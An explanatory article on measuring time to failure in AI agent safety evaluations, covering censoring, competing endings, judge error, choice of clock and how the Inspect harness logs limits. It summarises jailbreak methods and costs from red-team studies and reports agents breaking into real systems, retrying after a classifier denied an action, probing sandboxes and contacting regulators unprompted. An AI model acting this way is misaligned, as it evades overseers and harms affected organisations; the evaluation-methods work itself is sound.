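# Measuring time to failure in AI agent evaluations when runs end for other reasons

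## Why a run that stops early is hard to count

Measuring an AI agent's time to failure means running it many times and recording how long each run goes before something bad happens. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run code, browse the web or send messages over many steps. The bad event may be a jailbreak, in which someone gets the model to help with a request that its developer trained it to refuse, or an action outside the limits that the operator set. Many runs stop before any such event because the budget runs out, a server crashes, the agent finishes or gives up, or a monitor halts it. From such a run we know that the agent behaved acceptably until the run stopped, but not what it would have done next.

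Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has methods for incomplete records like these. Statisticians developed many of them for clinical studies, where patients move away, withdraw, or die of something other than the disease under study. Competing-risks methods handle the last case, in which one event rules out another.

### Red-team runs and autonomy runs

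In a red-team evaluation, the tester plays the attacker. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) automated this process. It used 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, a public set of test tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. For each prompt, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies against the target model, with at most ten conversational turns per strategy, while other models judged whether the target had refused or complied. The testers stopped work on a prompt at the first jailbreak, or after ten strategies without one.

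A *run* is one execution of an agent or an attack on one task, so each of the 176 prompts gives one run per target. The *failure* is the event that the evaluators time, here the jailbreak. They measure time in *attempts*, and each attempt here is one strategy. The *budget*, K, is the maximum number of attempts per run, here ten. An *ending* is whatever stops the run, including the failure.

An autonomy evaluation usually has no attacker. Evaluators give the agent a task, such as a security exercise inside a sealed test network, and watch whether it oversteps its permissions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes such a run as a series of attempts up to a budget K. After each attempt the run continues or ends, and it can end in several ways: the agent completes the task by approved means, it stops safely by declaring the task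 infeasible or passing it to a human, it produces an effect outside its permitted scope, or a monitor shuts it down. Only the out-of-scope effect counts as a failure here.

Some evaluations are simpler because runs that don't fail all end the same way, though this is rare in more realistic work. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed reward, and collected 84,540 runs from eight model families. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. Taking the small reward counted as failure, and it happened in 14,025 runs. Apart from a handful of invalid records, the other runs all reached step 20, because the agent could not finish early or hand the task back.

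### When a failure comes, as well as whether

A plain success rate records only whether the failure occurred within the budget, which can hide large differences. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, describes two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on models released six months apart. Expert testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in both models, so the two would score the same on whether their safeguards broke. But the testers needed only 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness for one model, while the other took them more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

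An evaluation can also measure the money spent before a failure instead of the time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. The testers found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000, if it exists.

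Talokar and colleagues object to the bare success rate for the same reason, that it ignores how much effort the attack took. They instead add up the fraction of prompts jailbroken within the first strategy, within the first two, and so on up to ten. Suppose two targets are each jailbroken on half the prompts, so both have a success rate of 50%. The sum is 10 × 0.5 = 5 if one target's jailbreaks all come at the first strategy, and 0.5 if the other's all come at the tenth.

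A more basic reason to record times is that the probability of failure can change during a run. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) counts how many responses a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If every response independently has the same probability p of being unsafe, the wait has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, so p determines the whole distribution. But an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal changes the probability as the conversation goes on. No single p then describes the process, but the time of the first failure is still well defined.

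Early and late failures may also differ in kind. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the reasons that agents wrote down just before taking the reward. Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6% of failures in the first six steps and 16.0% in the last six, when the most common category was weighing costs and benefits. The stated reasons may not reveal what caused the choice, but the shift is still a reason to check the timing of failures before pooling them.

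### One hundred runs

In an invented example, an evaluator runs the same attack 100 times against one target, with up to three attempts per run. The target can end a conversation and sometimes does. After the second attempt, a server fault ends nine runs.

| Attempt | Runs at risk | Jailbreaks | Conversations ended by the target | Crashes after the attempt | Runs that reach the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
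| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | | 21 | 42 | 9 | 28 |

The *risk set* at a given attempt is the set of runs still going, and so still able to fail. At attempt 3 it contains 40 runs, because 17 have already ended in a jailbreak, the target has closed 34, and nine have crashed.

The *hazard* of failure is the probability that a run still going fails at the next attempt. Jailbreaks drop from 10 to 7 to 4 only because fewer runs remain. The hazard is 10% each time (10/100, then 7/70, then 4/40), so the target is not growing more resistant. Each kind of ending has its own hazard, which statisticians call a cause-specific hazard. The hazard of the target ending the conversation is 20% at every attempt.

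This arithmetic requires the column of runs at risk, which readers can seldom rebuild from published evaluations. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent faces a constant hazard during a task. On this model, a long task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt, so the agent's chance of success decays exponentially with the length of the task, measured as the time a human would need. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should then be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues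 that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot support that conclusion either. If every task had a constant hazard, but a different one, the pooled data would show the same decline, because the tasks with high hazards would fail first and those remaining would have lower hazards.

The *survival curve* gives, for each attempt, the probability that a run has not yet failed. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses it for conversations in which hostile follow-up questions push a model toward a wrong answer. Its value at round 5 is the probability that a conversation gets through five rounds without a wrong answer. Talokar and colleagues plot the complement, the probability that a jailbreak has occurred by a given strategy, so their curves rise instead of falling.

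### Censored runs and competing events

*Censoring* means that observation stops before a failure occurs, although one could still have happened later. The nine crashed runs are censored after attempt 2 because attempt 3 might have worked if the server had stayed up. The 28 runs that reached the budget are censored after attempt 3 because a fourth attempt might have worked. The $14,000 estimate for the two strongest models in FAR.AI's tests can likewise be read as a lower limit on a cost that nobody has observed. Treating a censored run as proof of safety can mislead badly when failures are rare. Davidov and colleagues describe an unsafe response that occurs once in a million tries. An evaluator who draws ten responses will almost certainly miss it.

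A *competing event* is an ending that prevents the failure from happening in that run. The 42 conversations that the target closed ended in competing events, because a closed conversation allows no further attempts. *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) gives the medical example of a cancer patient who dies of a heart attack and so can no longer die of cancer. Daniel Bernoulli worked on this problem in the 1760s, when he estimated what mortality would be without smallpox. Prentice and colleagues gave the subject its modern form in 1978, basing it on cause-specific hazards, which analysts can estimate from the endings they observe.

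Most published time-to-failure work on agents uses the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of a survival curve from censored data. The method keeps a censored run in the risk set until it stops. This is sound only under *independent censoring*, meaning that, given what the evaluators have recorded, runs that stop at some attempt would have failed later at the same rate as those that continue. In the example, the nine crashed runs would have faced the same 10% hazard at attempt 3 as the 40 that continued, so about one of them would have ended in a jailbreak. This assumption is plausible if a power cut caused the crashes, but much less so if long, tool-heavy conversations overloaded the server and those were also the conversations in which the attack was making progress.

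A run that stops at a budget fixed in advance is easy to handle, because the cut-off does not depend on how the run is going. Davidov and colleagues let the number of responses vary with the prompt, but they set it before sampling begins, because a limit that changed in response to the model's answers would make the stopping time depend on the failure time.

If an analyst also enters the 42 closed conversations as censored, the calculation assumes they were still open and producing jailbreaks at the usual rate. Sierra and colleagues note that medical practitioners often treat deaths from other causes this way, and that doing so overstates the risk of the event of interest. The Aalen–Johansen estimator instead handles the two kinds of ending separately.

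### Three fractions from the same runs

An evaluator in a hurry might skip survival methods and simply divide. The numerator is 21 jailbreaks whichever way one does it, but the denominator depends on which of the stopped runs the evaluator decides to keep:

| Runs kept | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 21/100 | 21% |
| All runs except the crashes | 21/91 | 23% |
| Only jailbroken and full-length runs | 21/49 | 43% |

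Keeping all 100 runs treats the nine that crashed as if a third attempt would certainly have failed. The 21% figure is therefore probably a little lower than the attack's success rate would be on working servers.

Dropping the crashed runs because they are incomplete pushes the figure up. A run could crash after attempt 2 only if the target had withstood both attempts, so discarding those nine runs removes 18 attempts that the target survived and no jailbreaks.

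The 43% comes from counting only runs that ended in a jailbreak or reached the budget. This excludes all 42 conversations that the target closed, so a safeguard that works by closing conversations gets no credit. It can also make a better safeguard look worse. Suppose the target ended half of the open conversations at each attempt instead of a fifth, with the jailbreak hazard still at 10% and no crashes. Of 1,000 runs, 156 would end in a jailbreak and 64 would reach the budget. The share of all runs ending in a jailbreak would fall to about 16%, but the share among counted runs would rise to 71% (156/220).

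## Defining the failure and the clock

The hundred-run example relied on the assumptions that everyone would recognise a jailbreak and that one attempt was as good a unit of time as any other. Evaluators have to define the failure and choose the unit of time before the first run, because these choices determine when each run stops.

### What counts as failure

Many responses are neither refusals nor jailbreaks. A model may answer vaguely, answer a different question or produce nonsense. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how much results depend on which responses count as jailbreaks. They ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open-weight models on the same 50 harmful requests and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences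 gave each response a risk score. A larger language model applied a written rubric that rewarded specific and convincing answers.

One of the attacks translates a request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English. No method was the strictest for every attack. An attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story succeeded in 0% of cases by the classifier and 37.3% by the rubric.

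In a time-to-failure study, changing the definition of failure can change when a run fails as well as whether it fails. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sorted responses into five levels and counted two as jailbreaks: full compliance, and responses that decline the final goal but supply usable steps toward it. If only full compliance counted, some runs would fail later and others would reach the budget without failing.

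Evaluators of agents also have to choose whether to define failure by what the agent says or by what it does. Talokar and colleagues declare a jailbreak when a judge model decides from the conversation that the target has completed every phase of the attacker's plan. They also score the agent's tool calls, for example on whether it used the right tools in the right order. For GPT-5.1, prompts that named the available tools raised the tool-call score from 31.4 to 36.7 but lowered the jailbreak rate from 49.8% to 38.6%. The margins of error are wide, at 7 to 10 points either way, but the two measures can diverge. Some targets completed a phase from their own knowledge without calling a tool. Evaluators should measure the time to the tool call if they are worried about harmful actions, or to the text if they are worried about harmful information.

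### When the judge is wrong

Most red-team evaluations leave the verdict to a second language model, and its mistakes distort the recorded times. Let p be the probability that an attempt really produces a failure. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the recorded hazard is

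h = ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose a judge detects 94% of real failures (s = 94%) and wrongly flags 1% of other attempts (f = 1%). If the target really fails on 1% of attempts, the recorded hazard is 0.94% + 0.99% ≈ 1.9%, about twice the true one. Over ten attempts, the evaluator would record a jailbreak in 18% of runs when the true figure is 10%, and about half of the recorded jailbreaks would be false.

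Such a judge can still score well in validation. Talokar and colleagues had people check 260 verdicts from the model that decides whether a phase is complete, and found a precision (the share of its flags that were right) of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.94. The judge in the example would match both figures on a test set in which half of the responses were real failures. If only one response in a hundred were a failure, its precision would fall to 0.49. Evaluators of robust models therefore need the false-positive rate on harmless responses, because precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision when failures are rare.

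False positives accumulate because each attempt gives the judge another chance to err. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak. With one try per request, no response counted as a success under any of the three scoring methods. After 100 tries per request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the rubric. Repetition exposed some unsafe behaviour, but incoherent and unrelated text also passed the keyword test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem with best-of-N, an attack that resends random variations of a prompt until a judge flags a response. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

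The same problem could affect Topol's results. The judge model disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of 749 test cases, a figure that includes both false positives and false negatives. Llama 3.2, one of the targets, had six jailbreaks in roughly 560 judged responses. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, it would report about that many jailbreaks for a model that never failed.

False positives are also hard to correct, because the run stops at the flag. If a person later reads the transcript and overturns the verdict, the run becomes censored at that attempt. This censoring may not be independent, because wrongly flagged responses may have been closer to real failures than most.

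A false negative leaves a failed run in the risk set. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail at the first attempt and the judge catches 16. The risk set at attempt 2 then holds 84 runs, four of which have already failed. If the attack keeps working, the judge may catch those four later and record times that are too long. Or an agent that has leaked a file may finish its task, leading the evaluator to record an ordinary success. A second reading of the transcript can assign the failure to the attempt where it happened.

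Using several judges can reduce both errors. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three models score each response from 1 to 5 and declared a jailbreak when at least two gave it 4 or more. All three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks in that small study. In several other rounds, one judge alone would have given the wrong verdict, assuming the panel's was correct. Three models with similar training may still make the same mistakes. If the budget allows, evaluators can also let a random sample of flagged runs continue until a person has confirmed the flag.

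Some failures can be identified with little judgement. In the marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, the agent fails when it gives one exact sentence as its answer, so a program can detect the failure.

### What counts as time

An attempt can be one repeat of a prompt, one conversational turn, one tool call or one whole strategy. Evaluators can also measure time in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), in a tester's working hours or in wall-clock time. In Ord's half-life model, time is how long a human would need for the task.

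Switching between these clocks only rescales the axis if every attempt is the same length on each clock, and attempts usually aren't. In the hundred-run example, the hazard of a jailbreak is 10% at each of three attempts. Suppose the first attempt uses 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the third 3,000, because the target processes the whole growing conversation again each time. The hazard per thousand tokens is then 10%, about 5% and about 3.5%, so the target appears to become harder to jailbreak as the conversation goes on, even though the hazard per attempt is constant.

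When costs differ between runs as well, the clock can change the order of the failures and which runs look censored. Here are four invented runs, which the evaluator allowed to continue until the attack worked:

| Run | Turn of first jailbreak | Tokens used by then | With a budget of 4 turns | With a budget of 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30,000 | Failure | Censored |
| B | 3 | 9,000 | Failure | Failure |
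| C | 6 | 15,000 | Censored | Failure |
| D | 8 | 40,000 | Censored | Censored |

The success rate is 50% under either budget, but only run B fails under both. Run A, in which the agent read long documents, has the shortest time to failure in turns and the third shortest in tokens.

In experiments by Talokar and colleagues, the attacker's messages for the same phase of an attack took 2.32 times as many tokens in Urdu as in English, and 4.97 times as many in Telugu. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard of a jailbreak per strategy was 1.18 to 2.08 times as high in Urdu as in English (95% confidence interval). If total cost grows in proportion to message length, dividing by 2.32 shows that the hazard per token was only about 0.5 to 0.9 times as high in Urdu. Urdu is then the better language for an attacker who can try a limited number of strategies, and English is better for one who pays by the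 token.

Counting responses can also hide work done before the target answers. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested adds a string of optimised text to the request. For each request, it runs 250 optimisation steps, with a batch of 512 candidates at each, but collects only one final response, so all of this counts as a single attempt when the clock counts final responses.

Conversely, the clock can advance when failure is impossible. Owiredu-Ashley used a language model as the attacker, and three times it refused to write an attack. Each refusal used up a round without testing the target, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so two conversations that went the full ten rounds contained only eight and nine attacks. Wall-clock time is worse in this respect. A run can't fail while it waits for a busy server, so slow servers lower the measured hazard per minute.

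The best clock depends on what the result is for. Tokens or money suit a question about an attacker's costs, while tool calls or hours of operation suit an operator who wants to know how long an agent can work unsupervised. Logging several clocks takes little effort and lets others redo the analysis, but the main analysis should use the clock on which the budget was fixed. If every run stops after ten turns, all the unfailed runs are censored at the same point on the turn clock but at many different points on the token clock, with wordy runs censored later than terse ones. If wordiness is also related to the chance of failure, the censoring on the token clock is no longer independent.

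The clock also needs a starting point. *Time-To-Inconsistency* starts it after the model answers a question correctly, and excludes conversations that began with a wrong answer. That suits a study of whether pressure can sway a model from a right answer, but it means the nine models are compared on different sets of questions, and the weaker models' sets are probably easier.

### What the published studies timed

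Four of the studies in this table apply survival analysis. Owiredu-Ashley's is a pilot that reports averages.

| Study | Failure | Clock and horizon | Size | Other ways a run could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topol | Usable help with a harmful request | 10 repeats of one prompt | 60 prompts on each of 3 models | None |
| *Time-To-Inconsistency* | First wrong answer | 8 follow-up turns | 36,951 turns from 9 models | None |
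| Bogdanov and colleagues | Taking the small reward | 20 steps | 84,540 runs on 8 models | None, but 15 invalid runs dropped |
| Talokar and colleagues | All phases of a harmful plan completed | 10 strategies of up to 10 turns | 176 prompts per target and language | None |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Two of three judges give 4 or 5 | 10 rounds | 15 conversations on 3 models | Two attacker refusals in a row |

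Topol drew the 60 prompts from three categories of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and sent each one word for word until the model complied or ten tries had failed. Phi-3 Mini complied with 52% of the prompts, Llama 3.2 with 10% and Qwen3 with 7%. All three are small models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The hazard for Phi-3 Mini fell over the ten tries. A simple explanation is Zhao's point about mixed difficulty, that the prompts that break the safeguards most easily do so first. Topol instead describes the first six tries as a window in which the safeguards weaken. But if each try starts in a fresh conversation, as the protocol suggests, earlier tries can't weaken the safeguards because the model has no record of them.

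*Time-To-Inconsistency* used 700 questions from 39 academic subjects, with follow-ups ranging from "Are you sure?" to a false claim of expertise. In a held-out set of 140 conversations, 88 failed and the other 52 were still correct at the eighth turn. The study found that an abrupt change from one user message to the next raised the hazard, whereas a large total of such changes over the conversation seemed to lower it. But if the analysis adds up changes only until the failure, long survival may cause the high total rather than result from it, because longer conversations have more changes to add up.

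In the four survival studies, only the horizon stops a run that hasn't failed. A refusal counts as a survived attempt, and the target can't close the conversation or hand back the task. In the design by Talokar and colleagues, the ten-turn limit ends the strategy but not the run. Owiredu-Ashley's rules allowed another ending, but it never cut a conversation short. This follows from the average number of rounds for each target, which is possible only if all 11 conversations without a jailbreak lasted the full ten.

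In designs like these, the Kaplan–Meier curve at the last attempt equals the share of runs that have not failed. Topol's figures for Phi-3 Mini match this, with 52% jailbroken and 48% surviving. The method also shows when runs failed, but there is no uneven censoring to correct for.

Topol uses "informative" in two senses when describing its censoring, which could confuse readers who know the statistical term. The paper calls the censoring "informative" because a prompt that survives ten tries is evidence of robustness. In statistics, informative censoring is the opposite of independent censoring. The limitations section uses the standard sense and assumes that the censoring is non-informative, which is safe with a fixed limit of ten tries.

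### Medians that the data cannot support

The median time to failure is the first attempt by which at least half of all runs have failed. If fewer than half fail before the horizon, the data can only show that the median lies beyond it. Several published medians break this rule:

| Study and group | Reported median | Runs that never failed | Median the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topol, Llama 3.2 | 2 | 90% | More than 10 |
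| Topol, Phi-3 Mini | 2 | 48% | Between 6 and 10 |
| Topol, Qwen3 | 6 | 93% | More than 10 |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, all models | 17 | 82% | Beyond the last step |

Topol's medians make sense only if they cover just the prompts that were jailbroken. For Phi-3 Mini, 57% of prompts survived five tries and 48% survived ten, so the median over all prompts lies between the sixth and tenth tries. The reported medians are the same for Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2, although Phi-3 Mini was jailbroken on 31 prompts and Llama 3.2 on six. For misinformation prompts, Topol contrasts a median of 1 for Phi-3 Mini with 7 for Llama 3.2 and 8 for Qwen3, but the 7 comes from a single jailbroken prompt and the 8 from three. The paper's survival curves don't have this problem, and they show that Phi-3 Mini is by far the weakest of the three.

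Bogdanov and colleagues describe their 17 as the median among the agents that took the small reward, which would make it the same kind of figure as Topol's, but their other results rule this out. They report 16.47 as the *restricted mean survival time*, the average number of steps a run lasts, counting only up to the horizon. The 82.45% of runs that waited to the end lasted 19 steps each, contributing 15.67 steps to that average. The remaining 0.8 or so comes from the 17.55% that failed, so those runs lasted about 4.6 steps on average. If half of them had failed at step 17 or later, their average would be at least 8.5.

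The reported median of 17 steps is 16.9785 before rounding, which cannot be the median of whole numbers. An appendix labels the corresponding figures for each social condition as means across cells, where a cell is one combination of model and experimental condition. So the 17 is most likely an average of 512 cell medians, with the horizon used as the median in cells where most agents waited to the end. The 17.6% failure rate looks like a similar average, because 14,025 failures in 84,540 runs is 16.6%.

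The same team's companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), supports this reading. It reports a median of 14.8 minutes for 19,200 runs of one model, where a minute is one step. But 75.9% of those agents never took the reward, so the median for all runs lies beyond the horizon. About half of the agents that took the reward did so at the very start, so 14.8 minutes cannot be the median among failures either.

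*Time-To-Inconsistency* handles the problem better, adding a plus sign to medians that run into the eight-turn limit, as in "8.0+".

Averages over failed runs alone have the same weakness as Topol's medians. Owiredu-Ashley reports a mean jailbreak round of 1.25, which covers only the four conversations that ended in a jailbreak. A safeguard that prevented only late jailbreaks would lower this average and make the target look easier to break. The restricted mean avoids this by including every run. Manakina and colleagues compute it by adding up the probabilities of still being unfailed at the start of each step:

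RMST(τ) = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(τ − 1),

where τ is the horizon and S(0) = 1. In Owiredu-Ashley's data, three conversations lasted one round, one lasted two and 11 lasted ten, so the restricted mean is 115/15, or 7.67 rounds. The paper does report that number, as the average number of rounds completed.

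## Classifying and logging how each run ended

In the hundred-run example, the endings came already sorted into jailbreaks, closed conversations, crashes and runs that reached the budget. A real log may show only that a run hit a limit or raised an error. The evaluator then has to decide whether to treat the run as censored or as having ended in a competing event. Three questions help:

1. Could the failure still have happened if the run had gone on?
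2. Did anything in the course of the run bring the ending about?
3. Would the same ending occur in deployment?

An ending is a competing event if it makes the failure impossible. For example, an agent that has finished its task and shut down can no longer exceed its permissions on that task.

If the failure could still have happened had the run continued, the classification depends on whether the same kind of stop would happen in deployment. A crash of the evaluator's own test server would not happen there, so the evaluator censors the run. A filter that closes suspicious conversations would also close them in deployment and prevent the same failures, so an evaluator who wants to predict failures in deployment should treat the filter's stops as competing events.

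Why a run ended matters most when the evaluator censors it, because censoring has to be independent of the time to failure. For example, if the server crashed because the agent was flooding it with login attempts, that agent may have been closer to breaking in than the others.

Comparing a test with deployment can also reveal a way for runs to end that the test lacks. Anthropic examined four incidents from 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the anti-hacking filters used in the released versions. When Anthropic later applied those filters to the transcripts of three incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each. The actual runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so the filters would probably have ended these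 runs near the start for an ordinary user.

### Ten common endings

The last column of this table gives the usual classification, which can change with the purpose of the study.

| Ending | Could the failure still have happened? | Did the run's course bring it about? | Would it occur in deployment? | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Yes | No, if set in advance on the study's clock | Only if users face the same limit | Censoring |
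| Crash | Yes | Sometimes, as when a long run exhausts the memory | Seldom in the same way | Censoring |
| Rate limit | Yes | Sometimes, as when heavy token use triggers it | Depends on the user's quota | Censoring, if it ends the run at all |
| Full context window | Yes, if the harness can shorten the history | Yes | Only if the product also stops there | Competing event if the product stops, otherwise censoring |
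| Operator stop | Yes | Only if the operator was reacting to the run | Seldom | Censoring |
| Provider refusal or filter | Yes, without the filter | Yes | If users face the same filter | Competing event for the product, censoring for the model alone |
| Task completed | No | Yes | Yes | Competing event |
| Agent gives up or escalates | No, if the stop works | Yes | If users' agents can also stop | Competing event |
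| Attacker gives up | Yes, with a more persistent attacker | Yes | Depends on the attacker | Competing event for this attacker, censoring for a more persistent one |
| Monitor halts the run | Yes, without the monitor | Yes | If the operator deploys the monitor | Competing event with the monitor, censoring without it |

A budget is the easiest case when it is the same for every run and uses the same clock as the analysis. Both classifications then give the same probability of failure by attempt K, because no run continues past K. The choice of classification matters when a limit stops runs at different points on the analysis clock, as a token limit does in a study that counts turns.

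The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A run that fills it can continue if the software replaces older messages with a summary, but the agent may then behave differently. Bouke cites an experiment from *The Missing Boundary* (2026) in which agents went beyond their limits in 87% of runs when the shortened history left out what they were authorised to do.

The evaluator should classify an operator stop by what the operator based it on. Shutting down every run at six o'clock creates ordinary censoring, but an operator who reads the transcripts and stops the alarming runs is acting as a monitor, so those stops count as monitor stops.

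An agent that hands its task to a human has stopped safely only if the operator approved that kind of handoff. In one test of a Claude 4 model, the agent contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. Bouke classifies this as an out-of-scope effect, so in a time-to-failure study it would count as a failure rather than a competing event.

A monitor ends a run only by halting it, not by observing it or blocking single actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with a classifier that denies dangerous actions, the model, Claude Mythos 5, often tried something similar after a denial. Monitors that halt runs tend to act when a failure looks near. For example, Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs, or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Censoring such runs as if they were no riskier than the others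 would probably understate how often the agent fails without the monitor.

### One ending, two classifications

Suppose an attacker makes up to two attempts per run against a model with a provider's filter. Of 100 runs, 20 end in a jailbreak at the first attempt, and the filter then stops another 40. The remaining 40 runs get a second attempt, and 8 of them end in a jailbreak.

If the evaluator wants to know how often the attack succeeds against the product, the 40 closed conversations are competing events, and the success rate is 28 out of 100 runs, or 28%.

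If the evaluator wants to know how often the attack would succeed against the model without the filter, perhaps because somemight steal the model and run it that way, the closed conversations are censored. The hazard is 20% at each attempt (20/100, then 8/40). If all 80 surviving runs had faced a second attempt at that hazard, 16 of them would have ended in a jailbreak, bringing the total to 36 of the 100 runs, or 36%.

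Unlike the 28%, the 36% depends on the closed conversations being no closer to a jailbreak than the open ones, and a good filter closes the ones that are closer. If half of the 40 closed conversations would have ended in a jailbreak at the second attempt, the total would be 48% (20 + 8 + 20).

### How Inspect limits a run

The harness is the software that runs the agent and records what happens. Its settings affect which endings occur and how they appear in the results. Inspect, the harness published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a well-documented example. It calls each run a sample, and UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes six built-in limits:

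| Limit | What it counts | When Inspect checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Every message in the conversation, including tool results | At each call to the model and whenever the conversation changes |
| Turns | Replies generated by the model | After each reply |
| Tokens | All tokens, output tokens only, or a weighted mix | At each call to the model |
| Cost | Dollars, from token use and a price list | At each call to the model |
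| Time | Clock time | Throughout the run |
| Working time | Clock time minus time spent waiting | Periodically, for example at calls to the model |

Only the turn limit stops every run after the same number of turns. Suppose the evaluator instead sets a limit of 30 messages, and each run opens with two. An agent that makes one tool call per turn adds two messages each turn and stops after 14 turns. An agent that makes five tool calls per turn adds six messages each turn and stops during its fifth turn. If agents that make many tool calls per turn are also more likely to exceed their permissions, the message limit stops the riskier runs after fewer turns.

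The two time limits treat waiting differently. When a provider's rate limit rejects a request, Inspect keeps retrying, with no maximum number of tries unless the evaluator sets one, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, the reference page for its main functions. The rate limit therefore pauses the run without ending it, and the pause counts toward the time limit but not the working-time limit. Under a time limit, a busy provider thus leaves the agent fewer turns, as does a slow monitor that must approve each tool call. Working time can also undercount, because it omits some activity that continues during a wait, and UK AISI advises evaluators to set a time limit as well.

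When a run reaches one of these limits, Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect. The score doesn't show that the run stopped early, so in a capability test, reaching the limit looks the same as giving a wrong answer. In a safety test whose scorer checks for violations, the same run would normally count as safe, because no violation occurred before the limit.

A run can continue after its log records that a limit was exceeded. If the main agent calls a helper agent as a tool and the helper exceeds its own limit, Inspect reports this to the main agent and the run continues.

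### Errors, refusals and missing verdicts

In Inspect, the first error in any run stops the whole evaluation by default, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. If the evaluator chooses to tolerate some or all errors, Inspect leaves the errored runs unscored and excludes them from the results. Another setting scores them on what they produced before the error. Inspect can also retry a run after an error, which may introduce bias, and it logs the errors that led to each retry.

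In the hundred-run example, leaving the crashed runs unscored would give the 23% figure, and scoring them as not jailbroken would give the 21%.

An evaluation that stops at its first error can also mislead, because its log has complete records only for the runs that had finished by then. If all the runs started together, those are the short ones, including any that failed early. Leaving out the unfinished runs removes attempts at which nothing went wrong, which inflates the estimated hazard.

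UK AISI's *Log Files* tells users to check that a log has the status "success" before they analyse it, but this check is not enough. After a crash, the evaluator can have Inspect record any stalled runs as terminated by the operator. The log may then have the status "success" even though those runs never finished.

Sometimes a run finishes but has no verdict. If a judge model's reply is unreadable, Inspect leaves the run out of the averages, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. Such a run is not censored, because nothing stopped it early. The evaluator should have the transcript judged again.

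Refusals need particular care because there are two kinds. In the jailbreak studies described earlier, the model wrote a refusal, which counted as a survived attempt, and the attacker could try again. Claude 5 models also have separate safety classifiers that can decline a request. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect treats such a decline as ordinary output by default. The run then typically scores zero, the same as a failed task.

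The agent software determines whether a decline ends the run. One of Inspect's standard agents, react, stops at the first decline by default, while another, deepagent, retries up to three times. The evaluator can also count a decline as an error, which by default removes the run from the scores.

Another option is to hand the declined request to another model. For Claude Fable 5, the only permitted substitute is currently Claude Opus 4.8, and later turns in the run may go straight to it. The run should end at the handover if the study covers Fable 5 alone, but continue if the study covers a product that switches models in the same way.

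An analyst can classify many of these cases from the log. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields that Inspect saves for each run, including any error, the limit that stopped the run, the number of turns, the tokens and time used, and any switch to another model. The limit field includes a written reason, such as the documentation's example, "Tool call approver requested termination." In that example, a monitor or human reviewer stopped the run, so an analyst who reads every entry in the limit field as an exhausted budget would misclassify it.

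Inspect also logs any changes an operator makes to the limits during runs. If the operator extends the runs in which an attack is making progress, the censoring is no longer independent.

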